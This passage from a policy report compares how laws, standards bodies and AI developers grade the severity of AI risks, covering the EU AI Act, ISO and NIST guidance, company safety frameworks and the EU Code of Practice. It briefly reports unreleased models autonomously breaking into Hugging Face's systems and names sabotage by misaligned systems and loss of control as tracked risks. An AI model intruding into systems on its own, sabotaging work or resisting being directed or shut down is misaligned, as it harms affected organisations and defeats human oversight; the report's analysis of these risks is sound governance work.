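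The Article 51 threshold appears not to have changed since 2024. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Fernández Hernández, 2025) lists the articles that the Commission proposed to amend in November 2025, and Article 51 is not among them. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, without a full legislative procedure, but does not seem to have done so.

Computation is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it measures danger only indirectly. It is a rough guide to what a model can do, which in turn only roughly indicates how much harm could follow. Better training methods let a later model match an older one with less computation, and a developer can improve a finished model without another large training run.

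The threshold is also in some tension with the definition behind it. The bar for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve, but the threshold stays at 10^25 until someone amends it. Over time, a growing share of the models above it will be well behind the best ones, and their providers will have a better argument for leaving the class. The Act relies on an exception to reconcile the fixed threshold with the moving definition. This may work well enough for deciding who owes extra duties, but it doesn't help decide whether a given risk is serious or catastrophic.

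### Guidance from ISO, NIST and the Council of Europe

None of the main AI risk standards provides severity tiers, even though they start from the harm.

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), which builds on ISO 31000, distinguishes consequences for the organisation from those for individuals and for society, and leaves the organisation to set criteria for all three.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines by which an organisation controls its AI work. The organisation must define risk criteria, assess each risk's consequences and likelihood, and determine its level. An auditor can certify an organisation against the standard. Certification shows that the organisation has a risk scale and uses it, but another certified organisation may use a completely different one.

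ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), on assessing the impact of AI systems, comes closest to the subject. It describes how an organisation should establish impact scales and thresholds for sensitive uses, but the organisation chooses the steps in the scales.

The US framework takes the same approach. In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), NIST defines risk by the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences, and asks users to document both. It leaves risk tolerance to the organisation and any applicable laws or industry norms. But it advises organisations to safely stop developing or deploying a system when "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks. NIST doesn't define "catastrophic", so a developer that reserved the word for human extinction could follow this advice without ever stopping.

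NIST published a companion for generative AI, the Generative AI Profile, in July 2024. It describes 12 risks in alphabetical order rather than by severity, from "CBRN" (help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) to weaknesses in the supply chain. The profile suggests that organisations define "risk tiers" for generative AI and gives factors to consider, such as the potential for malicious use and for harm to public safety or fundamental rights, but it supplies no tiers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for revisions to the NIST framework on misinformation, diversity and climate change, but not on severity.

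The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, adopted a method in November 2024 for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method, HUDERIA, is voluntary. It breaks severity into three parts and adds probability:

- scale: how grave the harm is for those who suffer it
- scope: how many people it affects
- reversibility: how far anyone can restore their earlier situation
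- probability: how likely the harm is

To apply these to the supermarket chain, suppose its program wrongly rejects 2% of the 200,000 applicants it ranks each year. The scale is moderate, since each of them loses one chance of a job. The scope is 4,000 people a year. Reversibility is poor once someone else has the job, although the applicant can look elsewhere. The probability that the program wrongly rejects at least some people is close to 1. This describes the harm far better than "high-risk" does, but HUDERIA sets no numerical levels for the four variables and no formula for comparing 4,000 lost chances with, say, one wrongful arrest. An earlier proposal from researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, included graded levels and scores.

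The AI Act has a similar gap. It will require public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before using them, but it does not include a scale for doing so. Mantelero (2024) examined which methodological criteria such an assessment should follow and compared several possible models.

### The European draft on risk management

European standards bodies had the best opportunity to fill this gap. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18228, to explain how.

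In 2024 the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC declined to develop two of the key standards together with ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). This may be partly because the European draft deals with harm to people and is explicitly not meant for risks that organisations themselves face, whereas the ISO approach includes both.

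The standards bodies missed the Commission's first deadline for the AI Act standards, April 2025, and its second, August 2025. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finished a draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public consultation. The formal enquiry among national members began in May 2026. In Germany, DIN took comments from 11 September to 11 November. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards and quality, lists the document as still under development, and one catalogue gives an expected publication date of 30 March 2027.

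The draft sets no acceptable level of risk and does not appear to set severity levels either. The English text circulated by Slovenia's standards institute defines severity as a "measure of the possible consequences of a hazard", with a note that this does not imply a numerical measure. The annexes give examples of hazards and advice on setting criteria, and discuss fundamental rights separately.

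A common scale would be hard to create because its definition of harm includes any interference with a fundamental right, even one that causes no material or immaterial damage and that the person never discovers. If a hiring program gives a stranger access to an applicant's personal details without permission, the applicant has suffered harm under this definition even if the stranger never uses them, but a scale that starts at "first aid" has no level for that harm.

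At the other end are absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, which nobody may limit even in a state of emergency. Putting every interference with such a right in the top tier would leave no way to rank events of very different gravity. Grading the interferences but declaring all of them unacceptable would mean that the grades had no effect on the decision. Most rights are not absolute, so the provider has to ask whether the law permits an interference before judging how serious it is, a step that has no equivalent when engineers classify brake failures.

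### Whether a standard should fix the scale

The most practical reason to leave scales open is that AI has so many uses. A supplier of hiring software needs to distinguish degrees of unfair treatment, while a supplier of lift controls needs to distinguish degrees of injury, from a bruise to death. Neither would use most of the other's scale. The European draft also allows other standards and regulations to require specific methods for particular kinds of system, so a committee on medical AI could set levels for that field without waiting for other fields.

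Standards committees also have a political reason not to publish a table that weighs different harms against each other, since they may lack the authority to decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one broken leg. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* questions whether product safety tools can properly protect fundamental rights, and whether the European standards organisations have the legitimacy to use them for this. National standards bodies are not elected, and companies employ many of the experts on their committees. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness in the development of AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

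But under an open standard the provider decides, and a software company has less democratic legitimacy than a standards committee and profits from a lenient scale. Suppose two suppliers sell the same hiring program. One rates severity by the effect on each applicant, calls a lost chance of a job "minor", and accepts the risk. The other counts the people affected, calls 4,000 wrongful rejections a year "critical", and redesigns the program. Both have a documented scale and an argument for it. An authority could challenge the first supplier's reasoning, since the draft calls for objective criteria and evidence, but only case by case. Once the standard carries a presumption of conformity, the authority will in practice have to show that a scale is too lenient.

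The political argument also combines two decisions that a standard could separate: how severe a harm is and whether it is acceptable. A standard could place 4,000 wrongful rejections in tier 3 without declaring tier 3 acceptable. The British register defines levels of impact but not how much risk the country should take, and the US military standard has fixed categories, but officials decide whether to accept each risk. A European standard could likewise define the tiers and leave acceptance to the provider, a regulator or a court.

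This reply works well for a single kind of harm and less well for several. Putting injuries, discrimination and invasions of privacy on one scale requires judging how much of one equals how much of another. The case for an open scale is therefore fairly strong for harms to rights, but weak for deaths and injuries, which other industries have graded for decades, and for the number of people affected, which only needs to be counted. A partial scale could set fixed levels for deaths, injuries and the number of people affected, and leave the seriousness of an interference with rights to be argued in words, much as HUDERIA does.

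Such a change may have to wait for a later edition. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional fast track for AI standards that skips the final vote if the enquiry goes well. In that case, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If prEN 18228 takes this route, a national body that asked for severity levels in 2026 might get them only after providers had built their own scales to meet the first edition.

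## Company capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Standards bodies left the choice of scale to the user, but the companies that build the most capable AI models began to write their own. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in late 2023, and more than a dozen developers had done so by mid-2025. These documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, mostly rate what a model can do rather than the harm that follows.

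The company frameworks share an if-then design. If a model reaches a stated ability, the company must have stated safeguards in place before it releases the model or, in some cases, trains it further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed its own members for *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) and says this design keeps companies from adding safeguards too early or too late.

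Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help a biology graduate make a known pathogen. It gives two groups of graduates the same laboratory planning tasks, one group with the model and the other with only a search engine. If the groups do equally well, the model is below the threshold and ordinary safeguards are enough. If the group with the model does far better, the company must block dangerous requests, protect the model from theft, and then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

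The Forum distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An "enabling capability threshold" is based only on what the model can do, while an "acceptable development or deployment threshold" is based on the risk that remains after safeguards. A better filter on requests can therefore bring a model back below the second kind of threshold but not the first.

A company judges severity before testing, when it decides which harms need a capability threshold. It may decide, for example, that the release of a pathogen is bad enough to need one and that a wave of tax fraud is not. The tests then measure only what a model can do. Such a framework in effect has a single severity tier, and it grades models by how much closer they bring people to causing harm that severe.

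### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It modelled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use, under which harmless bacteria need only basic precautions and the Ebola virus needs the strictest containment. The original levels were:

- ASL-1: no meaningful catastrophic risk, as with a chess program
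- ASL-2: early signs of dangerous abilities, but no more practical help than a search engine gives
- ASL-3: a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than search engines or textbooks pose, or a low-level ability to act autonomously
- ASL-4 and above: not yet defined

Anthropic also gave a rough scale for "catastrophic" harm, citing as examples thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would have been impossible without it.

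One weakness of the biosafety analogy is that laboratories know how dangerous Ebola is because it has killed people, whereas Anthropic had to infer a model's level from tests. Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, replaced predefined tests with a reasoned case that a model was still far enough from each threshold, partly because the most accurate tests kept changing.

That version also narrowed the meaning of "ASL-3", which had referred both to a dangerous model and to the precautions for it. From then on, the term meant only the precautions, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of this period allowed Anthropic to release a model with ASL-2 safeguards if it was well below the thresholds, or with ASL-3 safeguards if it had passed one. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not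 rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold.

It became even harder to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps the ASLs only as names for precautions already in use. Anthropic had found lists of controls for future abilities "overly rigid" and preferred to describe the argument a developer should be able to make that its models are safe. It conceded that developers might have very different ideas of a good argument.

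The new policy also splits the "then" part of the design in two. One column of its main table lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, and another lists what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend ASL-3 protections to more uses of its models, and it recommends that the industry adopt protections strong enough to defeat even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

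By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds:

- non-novel chemical or biological weapons: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage
- novel chemical or biological weapons: the model can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit
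- misaligned systems in high-stakes settings: companies or governments rely on AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automated research: AI can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress

In its 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models, Anthropic calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 (non-novel) and CB-2 (novel). It has already changed the definition of CB-2 while keeping the label. In February, the potential damage had to be far beyond that of COVID-19, and the model had to give significant help to, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support. In the July text, damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to replace a rare specialist. The threshold now requires less severe damage, but the ability it requires is more specific and probably harder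 to reach.

COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by official counts. The boundary for novel weapons, measured by deaths alone, is thousands of times higher than the 1,000-death threshold for "catastrophic" in Britain's National Risk Register.

Anthropic no longer gives thousands of deaths as an example of catastrophic risk, as it did in 2023. It now uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and deals separately with laws that attach numbers to the term. COVID-19 was not an existential threat, and it is debatable whether it fundamentally destabilised global systems, yet the policy treats a weapon on that scale as potentially catastrophic. An attack that killed 5,000 people would have fitted the 2023 examples, but it is unclear whether it would count in 2026.

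### A threshold for the speed of research

The threshold for automated research has no casualty figure. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the baseline rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. The danger is indirect, since faster progress could bring all the other dangers sooner.

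Twice the rate of progress means two years of ordinary progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together increase the effective scale of AI training ninefold in a baseline year. Two such years multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so a company that achieved that increase in one year would be at the threshold.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how Anthropic applied this. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the ninefold example, that would mean a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned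 against that view.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not. The statements are compatible because the first concerns a trend and the second a single model. But outsiders can't check the trend, because Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts to avoid helping competitors.

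There is a good reason to let a scale record expected threshold crossings, although the practice is strange. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research has happened, so a company that waited for proof would act late. However, the threshold then depends on a forecast by the company it applies to.

Crossing it does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, which other AI systems will search for threats, and tests of its models' alignment with human intentions. It promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations, for example when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model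 to January* that Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard of safety and security.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from late 2023, had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI rated each model in cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, both before and after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI promised not to release any model rated above medium. In the 2023 text, this limit applied to the rating after safeguards, so OpenAI could still release a model with dangerous abilities if the safeguards lowered its rating enough. If a model remained critical after safeguards, OpenAI could not develop it further.

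In April 2025 OpenAI reduced its scale to two levels. "High" refers to abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" to abilities that could create unprecedented ones. Before a High model is released, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

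OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2023 OpenAI used the same sum of money but gave the human toll only as "many individuals". It has since added a number for people, whereas Anthropic later dropped its number. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the 2025 definition equates one death with $100 million. The corresponding figure at the top of the British register is about £10 million per death.

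High and Critical share this definition but differ in how a model could contribute to the harm. A Critical model does not necessarily threaten more lives than a High one, so the two labels are not severity tiers like those on the US military's scale.

OpenAI also limited the dangers it tracks to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. It decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and would handle it through its terms of service and monitoring. In 2023, OpenAI had defined "critical" persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi agreed that persuasion needs a response from society but did not think this freed OpenAI from responsibility for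 it.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has "risk tiers" for harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber offence and weapons. Its terms match those in the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for providers to define such tiers. OpenAI therefore has at least two sets of graded dangers that don't cover the same subjects.

### The first Critical model

OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can meet either of two conditions:

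- without human intervention, it finds and exploits previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems
- given only a general goal, it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets

The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 revision's High threshold for cybersecurity vague and its Critical threshold extremely high.

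In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the models had met the Critical threshold on a plain reading, because they worked on their own over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. A break-in at one company also falls short of "many" critical systems, though the condition about new kinds of attack specifies no number of targets. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models met the threshold.

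Astra was a different model that OpenAI was developing at the time. In August the company could not rule out that it was Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for stronger safeguards during training. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which increases computation by roughly 20%.

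In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. The release was consistent with the 2025 framework, which allows a Critical model to be developed and released if the safeguards are sufficient.

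OpenAI may define the levels differently in future. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August. The September rating still used the existing threshold.

### Seoul, Google DeepMind and Meta

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, where governments could have asked for a common scale. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

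Under the commitments, companies set the thresholds themselves. They may base the thresholds on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or how they release the model, and should seek input from bodies such as their home governments where appropriate. The commitments do not define "severe" or "intolerable", but they led many companies to publish a framework, which at least lets outsiders see how the frameworks differ.

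Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In its September 2025 framework, a model reaches the weapons level if it could give people with low or medium resources help that would add expected harm "at severe scale". The company attaches no number to that phrase.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, leaves open the boundary of severe harm. It argues that society, not Google DeepMind, should set the boundary according to its tolerance for risk. Until society does, someone at the company must still judge whether a model has crossed it.

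Meta bases its 2025 framework on outcomes. It describes catastrophic scenarios, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, and then works out which abilities would make each one possible. Meta rates a model as Critical if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario, High if it would help significantly but not enough to carry it out, and Moderate if it would do neither. The rating also depends on how Meta plans to release the model, because users can strip the safeguards from a copy they control. The same model could therefore be Moderate as a service on Meta's own servers and High as a free download.

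| Company and version | Object rated | Levels | Harm and its numbers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Abilities and use of models, and the pace of AI research | Four thresholds, not one ranked scale | Global catastrophe, with no general number; COVID-19 as the minimum for novel weapons | Non-novel weapons: ASL-3 safeguards. Novel weapons: the same for more uses. Misalignment: published risk assessment. Automated research: more security, monitoring and review |
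| OpenAI, April 2025 | Abilities of models | Two | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | High: safeguards before release. Critical: also during development |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Abilities of models | One or two for each danger | "Severe scale", with no number | Stronger security and a documented case for safety before wide release |
| Meta, 2025 | A model together with its planned release | Three | Listed catastrophic scenarios, with no general number | Moderate: release. High: no release. Critical: halt to development |

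Three of these schemes use the word "critical", each with a different meaning. Meta uses it for the level at which development stops, while OpenAI uses it for the level at which development needs safeguards. Google DeepMind calls every threshold a Critical Capability Level, so its use of the word does not mark a higher step.

### What the Forum's members agree on

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum had six members with frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum found an emerging consensus on three kinds of danger: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), advanced cyber attacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes AI systems that pursue unintended goals or automate AI research. Each of the six frameworks covered at least two of them.

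The Forum also described what sets these dangers apart. The model must add to the risk already posed by existing tools. The harm must be severe and widespread, it must be sudden or irreversible, and there must be a credible route to it. A danger can qualify even if the company thinks it improbable, because the route only has to be credible.

Developers agree less on severity, and the Forum found no standardised quantitative definition across them. It described catastrophic potential as severe harm to many people or economic damage of tens of billions of dollars, a tenth of the scale in OpenAI's definition. A cyber attack that cost $50 billion would be catastrophic by the Forum's description but not by OpenAI's. The Forum cited two government definitions as parallels: the top level of the British register, and one from FEMA, the US emergency agency, which refers to "extraordinary levels" of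 casualties and disruption but gives no numbers.

The Forum pointed out that AI developers rely largely on qualitative judgement and expert opinion. That could explain the missing number, but it mainly makes likelihood hard to estimate, and a company can define a catastrophe as 1,000 deaths without knowing how probable one is.

A better excuse for not stating a severity boundary in deaths is that it would change few decisions. A model test measures something like the share of laboratory steps that a novice completes correctly, and no formula converts that share into a number of deaths. The boundary would mostly affect which scenarios a company tests for. It is still worth knowing, because a company with a boundary of 1,000 deaths would have to consider many chemical attacks that a company with a boundary of a million could ignore.

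### Marginal risk and "risk creep"

Companies also disagree about what to compare a model with. Some use a fixed baseline, which is the world at a set date, while others make a marginal assessment, comparing the model with the tools people already have when it appears, which may include rival models.

Anthropic chose a fixed baseline of 2023 for its initial assessments, and its threshold for novel weapons still refers to a world with only that year's AI models. Meta counts only "net new" outcomes, which people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. Microsoft also compares its models with freely available ones, and Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools. A new model could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not Meta's if a rival had recently released an equally capable one.

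Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company has released a model with similar abilities but without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other company. Google's framework also allows the company to adjust its measures based on what other developers do.

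The objection to marginal assessment is that many small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one, which the Forum calls "risk creep." If each new model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by 20% over the level before it, and every company accepts an increase of up to 25%, every model passes. Yet after ten models the chance is about 6.2 times (1.2^10) what it was at the start. If the 25% limit were measured from a fixed baseline, the second model would fail, because it would bring the total increase to 44%. A careless company can also raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

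Defenders of marginal assessment reply that a fixed baseline puts companies that keep to it at a disadvantage. If a dangerous model is already free to download, a company that withholds an equivalent one loses customers and protects hardly anyone. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, and a baseline from 2023 doesn't account for those changes. The Forum doubts that a company could keep to a fixed baseline for long without industry-wide or international rules.

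This answer works better for a single company than for the industry, because the chance of an attack still rises sixfold if all the developers in the example accept it. Clauses like OpenAI's offer some protection because they let a company follow a less careful rival in lowering safeguards, but not go first. If every developer kept to such a clause, none could go first, but a single developer without one could lower its safeguards and allow the others to follow.

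The Forum regards the choice of baseline as an open question. In one approach it describes, developers commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This could keep safeguards from getting weaker, but risk could still rise if models became more capable while the safeguards stayed the same.

Anthropic's 2026 policy adds some procedural limits. The company must acknowledge significant risks from its models in absolute terms, even if its contribution to the total risk is small. If a marginal argument contributes heavily to a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. These rules make it harder for executives to use the argument quietly, but they do not cap the total risk. Anthropic thinks that outside bodies with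 authority over all the leading developers would probably be the best judges of whether each developer's case for safety is good enough, and that countries should try to harmonise the evidence they require.

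## The EU Code of Practice, 2024 to 2026: tiers written by each provider

The EU has authority over every leading developer that offers its models in Europe. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. A company that signs the relevant chapter must write its own risk tiers for at least four kinds of danger and use them to decide whether to release a model.

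Developers of models with systemic risk must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. Signing brings them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might shape expectations in other countries.

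### From the first draft to the final text

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), drafts came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final text has 10. The third draft left out key performance indicators (KPIs), measurable signs that a provider has kept a commitment, and told readers not to expect any in the final Code. It strengthened reporting duties instead. KPIs could have set numbers that apply to every provider, though not necessarily a boundary between severity levels. Without them, the Code relies more on each provider's account of its own methods. The final text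 contains no common severity scale or ready-made tiers.

The Code resembles the if-then frameworks that companies had already written, but with tiers in place of capability thresholds. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft with what leading AI companies had already promised or done.

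### The steps in the final text

The final chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, describes a procedure that a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the market. The provider starts by identifying the model's systemic risks. Appendix 1.4 specifies four that every provider has to examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to obtain or more destructive
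- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, for example on power grids
- harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The provider must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Tiers are compulsory only for the four specified risks, and for any other risk the provider may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four when enforcement began. A provider can still argue that tiers are unsuitable for those threats.

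For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and then estimates its probability and severity. Measure 3.4 allows any adequate format for the estimate and gives three examples: a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. A regulator could calculate and compare expected losses using the percentages and euros, but not using words such as "critical". For example, a 2% yearly chance of €5 billion in damage is an expected loss of €100 million a year, while a 1% yearly chance of €20 billion is an expected loss of €200 million. Even the euro format leaves out deaths unless the provider assigns them a monetary value.

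The tiers come next. Under Measure 4.1, they must meet three conditions:

- The provider defines them in terms of the model's capabilities. It may add the model's behavioural tendencies, estimates of risk or other metrics, but these cannot replace capabilities.
- They are measurable.
- The model has not yet reached at least one of them.

The last condition ensures that there is always a further point at which a provider's own rules demand stronger safeguards. One tier is enough if the model is still below it. Once a model reaches the highest tier, the provider has to add another, so the top of the scale moves up as models improve.

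In the Code's glossary, a tier corresponds to a certain level of systemic risk, so a provider that measures an ability must also argue that the ability implies a particular level of risk. The provider must consider its severity estimate when judging whether the risk is acceptable, but no formula connects the estimate to the tier. If a provider learned that hospitals were far more vulnerable to cyber attacks than it had assumed, its severity estimate might rise tenfold while the model stayed in the same cyber tier. In this report's terms, the Code's tiers are capability thresholds, and the provider estimates severity separately.

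When the provider applies the tiers, the Code requires it to include an "appropriate" safety margin but suggests no size. The margin must allow for weaknesses in testing, improvements to the model after the assessment, and users getting around safeguards. Suppose the provider sets a tier at 60% on a test and knows that outside experts usually get scores about ten percentage points higher from its models than its own staff do. It would then be sensible to treat a score of 50% as reaching the tier.

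Under Measure 4.1, providers also assess whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. If four independent risks each had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 3.9% a year, and a provider might accept each risk but not the total. But providers need a common unit to calculate the total, and tiers for different abilities do not have one, so a provider cannot add a score for hacking to a score for persuasion.

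Measure 1.1 requires the provider to put all this in a written framework. For each tier, the framework outlines the safeguards the provider would need once a model reached that tier. For each risk with tiers, the provider also forecasts in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must explain its assumptions. The framework must also describe whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead.

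Under Measure 4.2, the provider may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or expects them to become unacceptable soon, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The provider decides what is acceptable by its own criteria but must justify its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

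### Two sets of tiers for cyber offence

Two imaginary providers, Alder and Birch, show how much freedom Measure 4.1 leaves. Alder gives its model 50 expert tasks, each of which requires it to break into a well-defended test network without human help. Birch asks 200 novices to each break into a simulated company network, half using its model and half using only a search engine.

| | Alder | Birch |
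|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Share of expert tasks the model completes alone | Success rate with the model, divided by success rate with a search engine |
| Tier 1 | 20% or more | 2 times or more |
| Tier 2 | 60% or more | 5 times or more |
| Newest model | 34%, so Tier 1 | 6% against 4%, or 1.5 times, so below Tier 1 |
| Safeguards at Tier 2 | Access for vetted customers only | Filters on requests and monitoring of accounts |
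| Forecast | Above Tier 1 by mid-2027 | Tier 1 during 2028 |

Both schemes meet the formal conditions, since they concern capabilities, are measurable, and include a tier that the newest model has not reached. Birch's method is a human uplift study, which the Code lists as an example of a model evaluation method.

The two tests may rank models in different orders, in which case no table could convert Alder's tiers into Birch's. Suppose model X completes 70% of the expert tasks alone but gives such confusing instructions that only 6% of novices succeed with it. Model Y completes only 10% of the tasks alone, but 24% of novices succeed with it, six times the rate with a search engine. Alder would place X in Tier 2 and Y below Tier 1, while Birch would place X below Tier 1 and Y in Tier 2.

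Events outside the two companies can also change a model's tier on one scale but not the other. If a new free tool raised the success rate of novices without the model from 4% to 10%, Y's 24% would be 2.4 times the baseline. Y would drop from Birch's Tier 2 to Tier 1 although the model itself had not changed, while its position on Alder's scale would stay the same.

Neither scheme measures how much damage an attack would cause. Alder could describe the severity as "critical" and Birch as "€1–10 billion", and the AI Office would not know which company expected the greater harm.

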